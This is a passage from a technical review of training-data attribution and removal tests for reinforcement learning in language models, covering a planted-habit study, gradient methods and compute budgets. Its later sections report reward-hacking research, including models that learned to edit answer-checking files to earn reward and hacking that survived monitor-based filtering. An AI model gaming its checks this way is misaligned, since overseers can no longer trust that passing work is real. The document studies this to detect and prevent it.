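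About 9% of all rollouts, or roughly 1,500 out of 16,000, were boosted. That is nearly half of the 3,200 rollouts in the first 200 steps. Since only half of the answers were eligible, roughly nine in ten early answers must already have contained the word.

The planted labels only approximately identify which answers caused the habit. Suppose answers A, B and C contain QZXBT and D does not, and the program picks A and B for the bonus. If the answers otherwise earn equal rewards, A and B get an advantage of +1, and C and D get −1. The update strengthens the habit by making A and B more likely and D less likely. It also makes C less likely, which weakens the habit, even though C's text may be identical to A's. A perfect attribution method would therefore give D some credit, but scoring against the planted labels would count that as a mistake.

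### Removing the boosted rollouts

To check whether the bonus had strengthened the habit, Nautiyal removed the boosted rollouts and retrained. The behaviour rate, measured on 20 prompts, fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts that had not earned the bonus did not change the rate on any seed.

These runs came from an earlier setup that closely matched the main one, except that the bonus applied throughout training. They also predate Nautiyal's checks that each run started afresh and processed the full number of rollouts. Those checks later revealed that one run had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt, so a similar fault could have gone unnoticed here.

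The average drop is 0.27, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.53. This is reasonable evidence that the boosted rollouts mattered as a group, but almost no evidence about any single rollout. If the group contained 1,500 rollouts with equal, additive effects, each would account for a drop of less than 0.0002. On seed 0, the rate was still about 0.65 after the removal, which Nautiyal attributes to the supervised warm-up.

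The size of the drop also depends on whether Nautiyal deleted the boosted rollouts or gave them zero weight, which the paper does not specify. With zero weight, unboosted answers that contained the word would keep their negative advantages, so part of the drop could come from updates that trained the model against using the word.

The three exact zeros in the random control are surprising, because a change in a single response would have moved the rate by 0.05. On seed 0 the rate with all the data was about 1.0, which may have been too firmly at its maximum for small changes to show. Or many of the randomly chosen rollouts may have come from groups with equal rewards, so removing them changed little or nothing. A stricter control would remove unboosted answers with advantages of similar size from the same steps.

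### Finding the right steps but not the right rollouts

Nautiyal compared three gradient methods: cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length; a version of TracIn that sums scores over several checkpoints; and a simplified version of TRAK. Each used a target gradient that represents producing QZXBT. A control ranked the steps by gradient size, with no target. Nautiyal measured each method's precision. If there are 1,500 boosted rollouts, precision is the share of the method's 1,500 highest-ranked rollouts that are boosted.

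| Ranking | All steps (seeds 0, 1, 2) | Early steps only (seeds 0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TracIn | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Random | 0.087, 0.100, 0.081 | 0.475, 0.476, 0.443 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |
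| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 |

Over the whole run, gradient size did about as well as the targeted methods. This is because the random bonus made rewards differ within groups, so fewer early groups had zero advantages, and early steps tended to have large gradients whatever their direction.

Among the early steps alone, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. Picking rollouts at random from the steps when the bonus applied would have beaten every method's overall result on every seed.

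No method could have done much better, because each step had one gradient and therefore one score for all 16 of its rollouts. Typically seven or eight of the 16 were boosted. A perfect ranking of the steps could gain only from random variation in that number from step to step, which limits precision to about 0.58. That is only 0.11 above chance, so the test could not show whether the methods can find individual rollouts.

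Nautiyal also included a baseline modelled on the single-round method of Hu and colleagues. It scored zero over the whole run because it covered only a late window, which contained no boosted rollouts. Hu and colleagues designed their method to explain one round at a time, so this is a poor test of it.

### Scoring answers one at a time

To get past this limit, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer. The training logs held only hashes of the original answers, so this test used new answers that the model generated at step 100. Each pair had one answer containing QZXBT and one without it, both from the same group. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranked the answer containing QZXBT higher, so chance is 0.5.

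This test is further from a removal test than the step-level comparison is. The model was never trained on the new answers, so removing them has no effect to predict. The test shows only whether gradients can be used to distinguish answers that show the habit from answers that don't.

By step 100, between 82% and 93% of answers contained the word, so an answer without it tended to have a low probability. A baseline that ranked answers by the average log-probability of their tokens, which Nautiyal calls fluency, therefore did well without using gradients. In the main test on seed 2, it ordered 72.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% for gradient size and 66.9% and 65.2% for the two cosine scores.

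Nautiyal then adjusted for fluency and used a more specific target: the gradient for a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient for the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. The results, with 95% intervals, were:

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
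| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

A researcher who ran only seed 1 could conclude that direction identifies the habit and size doesn't, but seed 0 supports the opposite conclusion. No seed met the criterion for success that Nautiyal had set before running the test, which required direction to beat both chance and gradient size with a sufficiently narrow interval.

The verdict also changed when Nautiyal generated a new set of answers from the same seed 1 model. The result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and its interval now included 0.5. This is a good reason not to rely on one set of answers, but the two results don't contradict each other. If their intervals are similarly wide, they differ by less than two standard errors, and their average of 0.575 is still above chance. They seem to conflict largely because each estimate was turned into a yes-or-no verdict.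 Nautiyal concludes that any directional signal is weak and that a single set of answers can't reliably detect it.

### A clearer signal at the trigger word

Nautiyal took the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone, instead of the whole answer, and compared it with two targets. On all three seeds, it was more similar to the target taken from places where the word appeared in real answers (cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295) than to the target taken from an artificial reply that began with the word (−0.027, 0.002 and −0.111).

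The difference shows that a target needs to match the context where the behaviour occurs. It also suggests that scores for whole answers did badly because QZXBT makes up only a few tokens of a long answer, and the other tokens dominate the gradient.

This is modest evidence for attribution, though, because it is not very surprising that the gradient for a word in one answer resembles the gradient for the same word in similar answers. Nautiyal also warns that the result may not extend to behaviours spread over a whole response, because the trigger is a single token whose parameters serve as both input and output. A useful control would repeat the calculation for a word that did not affect the reward. Nobody has yet tested whether these token-level scores predict the effect of removing training data.

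### Controls for a better test

A method should have to beat a baseline that knows nothing about the behaviour. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, show how gradient size can enter a score directly. They score a rollout by the dot product between its gradient $g_j$ and the average gradient of its minibatch of $b$ rollouts, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{score}_j=\frac{1}{b}\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j$$

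A rollout's score includes the squared length of its own gradient, which is always positive, so a rollout with a large enough gradient gets a positive score even if that gradient points against all the others. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection. Leaving the rollout out of the average removes the squared term, and this worked better in most of their experiments. But doubling the length of $g_j$ still doubles the remaining score, so a comparison with gradient size is necessary.

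The experimenter should also calculate the chance result and the best possible result before setting a threshold for success. In BehaviorTrace, this calculation would have ruled out the step-level test as a way to find individual rollouts. Saving the text of every rollout would have let Nautiyal score the original answers separately, and the text of 16,000 answers takes little space.

The gradients must also cover the parameters that matter. An early version of Nautiyal's code stored gradients for only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 rows of the model's token table. None of those rows belonged to the trigger tokens, so that version's scores were meaningless. The corrected version combines the gradients for all the parameters into 65,536 sums that approximately preserve dot products.

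Most importantly, one experiment should combine the removal test with the attribution scores. Nautiyal compared the scores with the planted labels, and separately retrained the model to check that the planted rollouts mattered. A full validation would run a top-k removal test for each method, with control sets of the same size chosen by gradient size, by fluency and at random from the same steps. It would also need several training seeds and several sets of generated answers from each model.

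### How far the results extend

BehaviorTrace is by Nautiyal, an independent researcher with a limited budget who tested one small model, one algorithm and one planted habit. For individual answers, Nautiyal tested only cosine scores, so TracIn and TRAK might do better on those than they did on whole steps. The explanation based on gradient size depends on GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it may not apply to PPO.

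The planted habit is also unusually easy to trace without attribution. Searching the rollouts for QZXBT and keeping those with positive advantages finds nearly all the boosted ones. Attribution would be more useful when the cause doesn't look like the behaviour, for example if rewards for short answers made a model less honest. Failing on this easy case is a bad sign for these methods, but succeeding would not show that they can find a hidden cause. A real habit may also lack a small, distinct set of responsible rollouts. Nautiyal cites earlier work in which the causes of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were spread so widely over the training data that filtering them out meant losing much of it.

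### Other removal tests in language models

Few other experiments have removed data and retrained to explain a behaviour that a language model acquired through reinforcement learning. Most experiments that remove data aim to improve training. For example, Liu and colleagues used RINSE to reduce GPT-Neo's toxicity and reached the same levels as ordinary PPO more than three times as fast. Shu and colleagues found that filtering episodes by score worked better than discarding a random half.

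*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with a loophole and stopped before hacking took over. It then used gradients to identify hacked answers and fine-tuned the model on the rest, which reduced hacking. But the fine-tuning was supervised, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the reinforcement learning had run without the hacked answers.

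The clearest result from removing data involves data used before reinforcement learning began. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles along with the files that checked the answers, so a model could earn the reward by editing those files. They first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) cheated. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. When they removed the cheating solutions and repeated the same GRPO training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

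That effect is too large to plausibly be seed noise, and a second experiment supports it. Khalifa and colleagues kept the warm-up at 2,000 examples and replaced some honest solutions with cheating ones. In three smaller models, cheating appeared later when the cheating share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. Because the total stayed the same, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

This case also shows why removal effects can't be treated as shares of the credit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated after the warm-up alone, and it didn't learn to cheat from GRPO without the warm-up. Removing either the cheating examples or the reinforcement learning therefore eliminates nearly all the cheating, so the two effects add up to almost twice the amount of cheating seen with both in place.

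Removing every visible instance of a behaviour may not be enough either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) dropped every rollout labelled as a reward hack from a 4-billion-parameter model's GRPO updates, but hacking still emerged on four of ten seeds.

OpenAI's goblin case raises similar difficulties outside the laboratory. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy personality's prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI also found many examples of the habit in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, so removing the rewarded rollouts alone might have left the habit in place. The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but did not report a controlled comparison to separate the effects of the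 two changes.

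## What the test costs for language models and what can stand in for it

Removal tests on language models are rare mainly because each removal needs many new training runs. The total cost is roughly

$$C=\kappa\,M R\,(Hc+e)$$

Here $M$ is the number of versions of the training data, $R$ the number of seeds for each version, $H$ the number of rounds retrained, $c$ the compute for one round, $e$ the compute for evaluating one trained model, and $\kappa$ the slowdown from deterministic execution. A test of a single removal has $M=2$, because every seed needs one run with the item and one without it. The formula leaves out the compute for attribution scores.

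### Two worked budgets

For their small runs in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with GRPO for 500 steps, using eight H20 GPUs. A run took about three days (576 GPU-hours) for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about seven days (1,344 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter model.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained another 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours on GB200 processors, which are much faster than H20s. They cite the same number of hours, on H800 processors, for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

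The budgets below use Huang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter run and Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-hour run. They rest on these assumptions:

- Each step counts as one round, so a round costs 1.15 GPU-hours in the small run and 13.5 in the large one.
- Evaluating a model costs as much as two rounds. In the small run, two rounds produce about 2,000 responses.
- The readout has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and coupled runs have a correlation of 0.5.
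- Removing one unusually influential episode changes the readout by 0.01, and removing a whole batch changes it by 0.05. Detecting these effects takes 196 and 10 coupled pairs.
- Coupled runs take 1.18 times as long as ordinary ones, the highest slowdown Xin and colleagues report for a whole training step with Detent. The design with 100 subsets uses independent seeds and has no slowdown.

| Design | Runs | Small run, 500 rounds | Small run, 10 rounds | Large run, 7,400 rounds | Large run, 10 rounds |
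|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One episode removed, 196 coupled pairs | 392 | 268,000 | 6,400 | 46 million | 75,000 |
| 100 subsets, five seeds each | 500 | 289,000 | 6,900 | 50 million | 81,000 |
| One batch removed, 10 coupled pairs | 20 | 13,600 | 330 | 2.4 million | 3,800 |

All costs are in GPU-hours. The two kinds of processor differ in speed, so the small and large runs are not directly comparable.

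On the eight-GPU machine, retraining the small model in full to test one episode would take almost four years, while testing a batch over ten rounds would take less than two days. For the large run, the ten-round batch test takes about 4% as much compute as the original training. These figures depend heavily on the assumed noise. With the spread of 0.30 from the planted-behaviour study, the single-episode test would need 36 times as many runs, and even the ten-round test on the small model would take about 230,000 GPU-hours.

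Using a smaller training run is often the easiest way to make a test practical. Nautiyal's whole run produced 16,000 responses, about as many as Huang and colleagues' run produced in 16 rounds. Liu and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds per round in LunarLander, so 500 ten-round runs there would take under two and a half hours, plus evaluation.

### Branches and short horizons

An experimenter can avoid repeating the early rounds by branching from the state saved just before the removed data enters training. If the removed item is equally likely to come from any round, this saves half the compute of full retraining on average. A test of one particular rollout is just as valid this way, but a general claim about similar rollouts requires branches from several runs.

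Branching mainly requires extra storage. A common way of training with Adam keeps about 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the state at every round of the large run would take about 830 terabytes. Saving every fiftieth round would take 17 terabytes, and the experimenter could reach any other round by replaying at most 49 rounds. The replay must be exact, or it will produce a slightly different policy from the one that generated the rollout.

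Exact replay is harder for large runs that collect rollouts and update the policy at the same time. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, the processors that generate responses receive new weights partway through a response, so which weights produced which token depends on timing. The experimenter would have to record and reproduce every weight change, or collect each batch with a fixed policy. Khatri and colleagues found that the second approach reached similar final performance but used compute much less efficiently, so a slowdown of 1.18 is probably too optimistic for a run like theirs.

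Shortening the horizon saves far more compute. Going from the full run to ten rounds cuts compute about 42-fold for the small run and 600-fold for the large one, but the test then misses any effect that appears later. Liu and colleagues varied the window of their RINSE filter from one to ten rounds on two simulated robots, and the benefit levelled off at about five. This is some evidence that a short window is enough, but the filter relies on approximate scores, which may become less accurate over longer windows even if the true effects keep growing. Five rounds also involve much more training on these robots, where PPO makes 20 passes over each batch, than in Huang and colleagues' runs, which split each batch into only two minibatches.

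Khatri and colleagues found that training methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot, and the same could be true of training data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of their large run and used it to closely predict the pass rate in the second half. An experimenter could try to extend a short test by fitting such curves to both runs in each pair, but this would help only if the errors in the predicted difference were smaller than the effect of removing the data.

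### Adapters and smaller models

With low-rank adapters (LoRA), the model's weight matrices stay frozen and training changes only a small correction to each one, built from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Liu and colleagues used rank 16 in their toxic-text experiments with GPT-Neo. Adapters reduce memory use, and hundreds of branches can be stored in little space, but the model still has to generate every response, so running time falls by less.

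Using adapters for the test is no compromise if the original run also used them. If the original run trained all the weights, switching to adapters changes the training algorithm, which may change the removal effect. An experimenter could check this by running a few large removals with adapters and again with all the weights trained.

A smaller proxy model can save much more compute when training data affects small and large models similarly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) tested this in supervised training by comparing models with 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on the same range of data distributions. The smaller models used 175 times less compute, but their losses correlated highly with the larger models' losses across the choices of training data. The strength of the correlation depended on the test data and the size of the proxy.

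The evidence from reinforcement learning is less encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained models of two sizes on the same six data sets. The best and worst data sets were the same for both sizes, but the order in between changed, and the rank correlation was about 0.52. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly better after training on DeepMath than on DAPO (15.4 against 15.0), while the 8-billion-parameter model did much better with DAPO (29.3 against 25.1). The small model's scores were so close together that chance could explain much of the reordering, and with only six data sets and no repeated seeds reported, the result doesn't establish that data effects fail to transfer. But it is a good reason not to choose between similar data sets using one run of a small proxy model.

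The smaller model also saved only a modest amount of compute. It had about a fifth as many parameters as the larger one but took 43% as many GPU-hours. A much smaller proxy would use less compute, but it might solve so few problems that most GRPO groups contained only wrong answers and contributed nothing to training.

A proxy also can't reproduce the removal of a particular rollout, because it generates its own responses. The experimenter can use it to test the effect of dropping a set of questions or changing the reward. The experimenter could train the proxy on the larger model's recorded responses, but that would be closer to fixed-buffer replay.

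### Getting more from each run

Removing data in larger units takes fewer runs, but doesn't show which member of a unit mattered. The experimenter can narrow it down by repeated halving. Suppose removing a batch of 1,024 rollouts clearly makes a habit less frequent. The next experiment removes half of the batch, and later ones split whichever half was responsible. If a single rollout caused the whole effect, ten halvings will find it, and the effect will stay the same size throughout. Each stage can reuse the runs in which nothing was removed.

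Halving works poorly when many rollouts contribute. If they contribute equally, each halving also halves the effect and quadruples the number of pairs needed. If both halves contain near copies of the same rollouts, removing either half may change nothing. Mistakes also accumulate. With a 10% chance of choosing the wrong half at each of ten stages, all ten choices will be right only 35% of the time.

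Another way to save runs is to stop as soon as the difference between paired runs is clear. This needs a stricter threshold, because every extra check is another chance for a false alarm. Checking five times at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. A standard correction keeps the rate at 5% by raising the threshold to about 2.41. For a design with an 80% chance of detecting the planned effect, checking five times at this stricter threshold saves about a fifth of the runs on average if the effect is as large as planned, but uses about a fifth more if there is no effect. The savings are greater if the effect is larger than planned.

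Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the effect, because the experiment is more likely to end when chance has made the difference look large. With coupled runs, stopping early may miss the rare seeds that account for most of the effect.

Several attribution methods can be tested on the same bank of retrained models, which divides the compute for an LDS among them. Vary and colleagues have published banks of results from their supervised experiments, which other researchers can use without retraining anything. The small run's ten-round bank of 500 models would take 6,900 GPU-hours, or about 690 per method if ten methods shared it. Using the noise correction with two seeds per subset instead of five would reduce the total to about 2,800 GPU-hours.

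A reinforcement learning bank should keep the trained models as well as their results, so that researchers can later measure behaviours nobody had thought of. Storing 500 models with 1.7 billion parameters takes about 1.7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. However, all the readouts come from the same training runs and share some noise, so twenty readouts provide less evidence than twenty independent tests. Researchers who repeatedly adjust a method to do well on one bank may overfit to it, so they should keep some subsets back for a final test.

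A bank covers only the starting round and horizon that its makers chose, and it can't be used for top-k removal.

### Training on one source at a time

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published a comparison that needs less compute, called source-level counterfactual attribution. They traced 1.45 million problems in public reinforcement learning data sets to 20 sources, such as competitions, web forums and textbooks. They then trained a separate copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on each source and compared it with the starting model. They reported results for 22 such models, including one trained on problems from evaluation benchmarks. At 576 GPU-hours each, these runs would have taken about 12,700 GPU-hours.

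The starting model averaged 15.5% on eight mathematics benchmarks. Training on GSM8K, the set of school problems, lowered this to 7.6%, while the other 21 sources raised it to between 19.6% and 21.9%. GSM8K is clearly different, but the other scores are so close that their order could be mostly luck, especially as the paper reports no repeated seeds. The order also depends on the metric. Olympiad problems ranked second to last on average accuracy, but second best on the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts.

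This comparison answers a different question from a removal test. Let $D$ be all the training data, $s$ one source and $f$ the readout. Training on one source measures the first quantity below, while removing the source measures the second, written here so that a positive number means the source helped:

$$f(\{s\})-f(\varnothing)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(D)-f(D\setminus s)$$

If two sources teach the same skill, each looks valuable when used alone, but removing either from the full mixture may change little because the other is still there. A source that helps only in combination with others looks useless when used alone, even though removing it from the full mixture may hurt performance.

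Huang and colleagues also label individual problems by whether the model could solve them before and after training on the problems' source, and call a problem learnable if the model goes from failing to succeeding. This doesn't show that training on the problem itself caused the change, since the model also trained on others from the same source. The labels can also be noisy. If each label depends on one sampled answer before training and one after, a problem that the model solves half the time both before and after will be labeled learnable a quarter of the time.

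Huang and colleagues did retrain models of both sizes on two data sets after removing the problems that overlapped with the evaluation benchmarks. Average accuracy rose in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the overlapping problems were harmful, because each comparison used one run per version and four rises out of four would happen by chance one time in 16. The smallest gain is particularly doubtful. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned DAPO data, their paper gives an average of 29.6 in one table and 29.3 in another, compared with 29.4 for the original data.

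### One extra training step

The tail-patch score avoids retraining from an earlier point altogether. An attribution method first picks the $k$ training examples that it considers most helpful for a given response. The experimenter takes one extra training step on those examples, starting from the finished model, and measures how much the probability of the response rises. With plain gradient descent and a small enough step, the change is approximately

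$$\log p_{\text{after}}(q)-\log p_{\text{before}}(q)\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\cdot g_q$$

where $q$ is the response, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_i$ and $g_q$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of example $i$ and the response. This is essentially the dot product that TracIn adds up over a run, so a tail patch mostly tests whether a method can predict the effect of one more step.

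*LoRIF* compared tail-patch scores with the LDS on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. To compute the LDS, it trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. The two measures had a nearly linear relationship across attribution methods and settings. The main exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations instead of its gradients.

This agreement is useful evidence that tail patches can stand in for the LDS when comparing gradient-based methods in supervised training. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because many of the points come from the same few methods with different amounts of compression. Heavy compression damages the scores, so it is unsurprising that both measures fall together. The agreement is also about a method's average quality, and doesn't show that a tail patch predicts the effect of removing any particular example.

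*LoRIF* then used tail patches on two models for which repeated retraining was too expensive. Both tests involved supervised fine-tuning data and 1,000 responses.

| Model | Training examples | Examples per extra step | Tail-patch score, LoGRA | Tail-patch score, best LoRIF setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 8 | 0.546% | 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 48 | 0.177% | 0.391% |

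Preparing the gradients for the best LoRIF settings took about 72 hours on one H200 processor for OLMo and 200 hours on two for Apertus, a small fraction of the processor time that hundreds of retraining runs would need. On OLMo, plain gradient dot products had a tail-patch score of 0.411%, lower than LoGRA's at the same level of compression, even though the approximation above would favour them. The step may have been too large for the approximation to hold, or the optimizer may have rescaled the gradients. The tail-patch score therefore depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the extra step, and *LoRIF* tuned the step size and batch size by hand for these models.

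Nobody appears to have shown that tail patches agree with retraining in reinforcement learning, and they may disagree for several reasons. A rollout's effect depends on its advantage, which came from comparing it with other answers from an earlier policy. The finished policy may give that rollout a very different probability, so PPO's clipping could block the step. If the model already shows the habit nearly every time, one more step can hardly raise its rate. Most importantly, the extra step comes after all the rollouts have been collected, so it can't measure how a rollout changed later data. Supervised training has no such feedback, as Rege points out, so agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement in reinforcement learning.

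Taking the extra step from the state saved at the rollout's own round would avoid the problems with old advantages and clipping, but it would still leave out later sampling. Including later sampling would require training for several more rounds, which would take as much compute as a short removal test.

Researchers would need to measure tail-patch scores and a noise-corrected LDS on the same runs to establish the agreement for reinforcement learning. The bank described above, with 100 subsets, two seeds and ten rounds, would take about 2,800 GPU-hours and be a reasonable start. A second bank that replays the old rollouts would show whether any disagreement comes from the sampling effect. The comparison should include many methods from different families, because a correlation of 0.9 across only six methods has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.99. It should also include controls that rank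 rollouts only by gradient size or fluency. Repeating the study with another task and with PPO would help show whether the agreement depends on how GRPO computes advantages.
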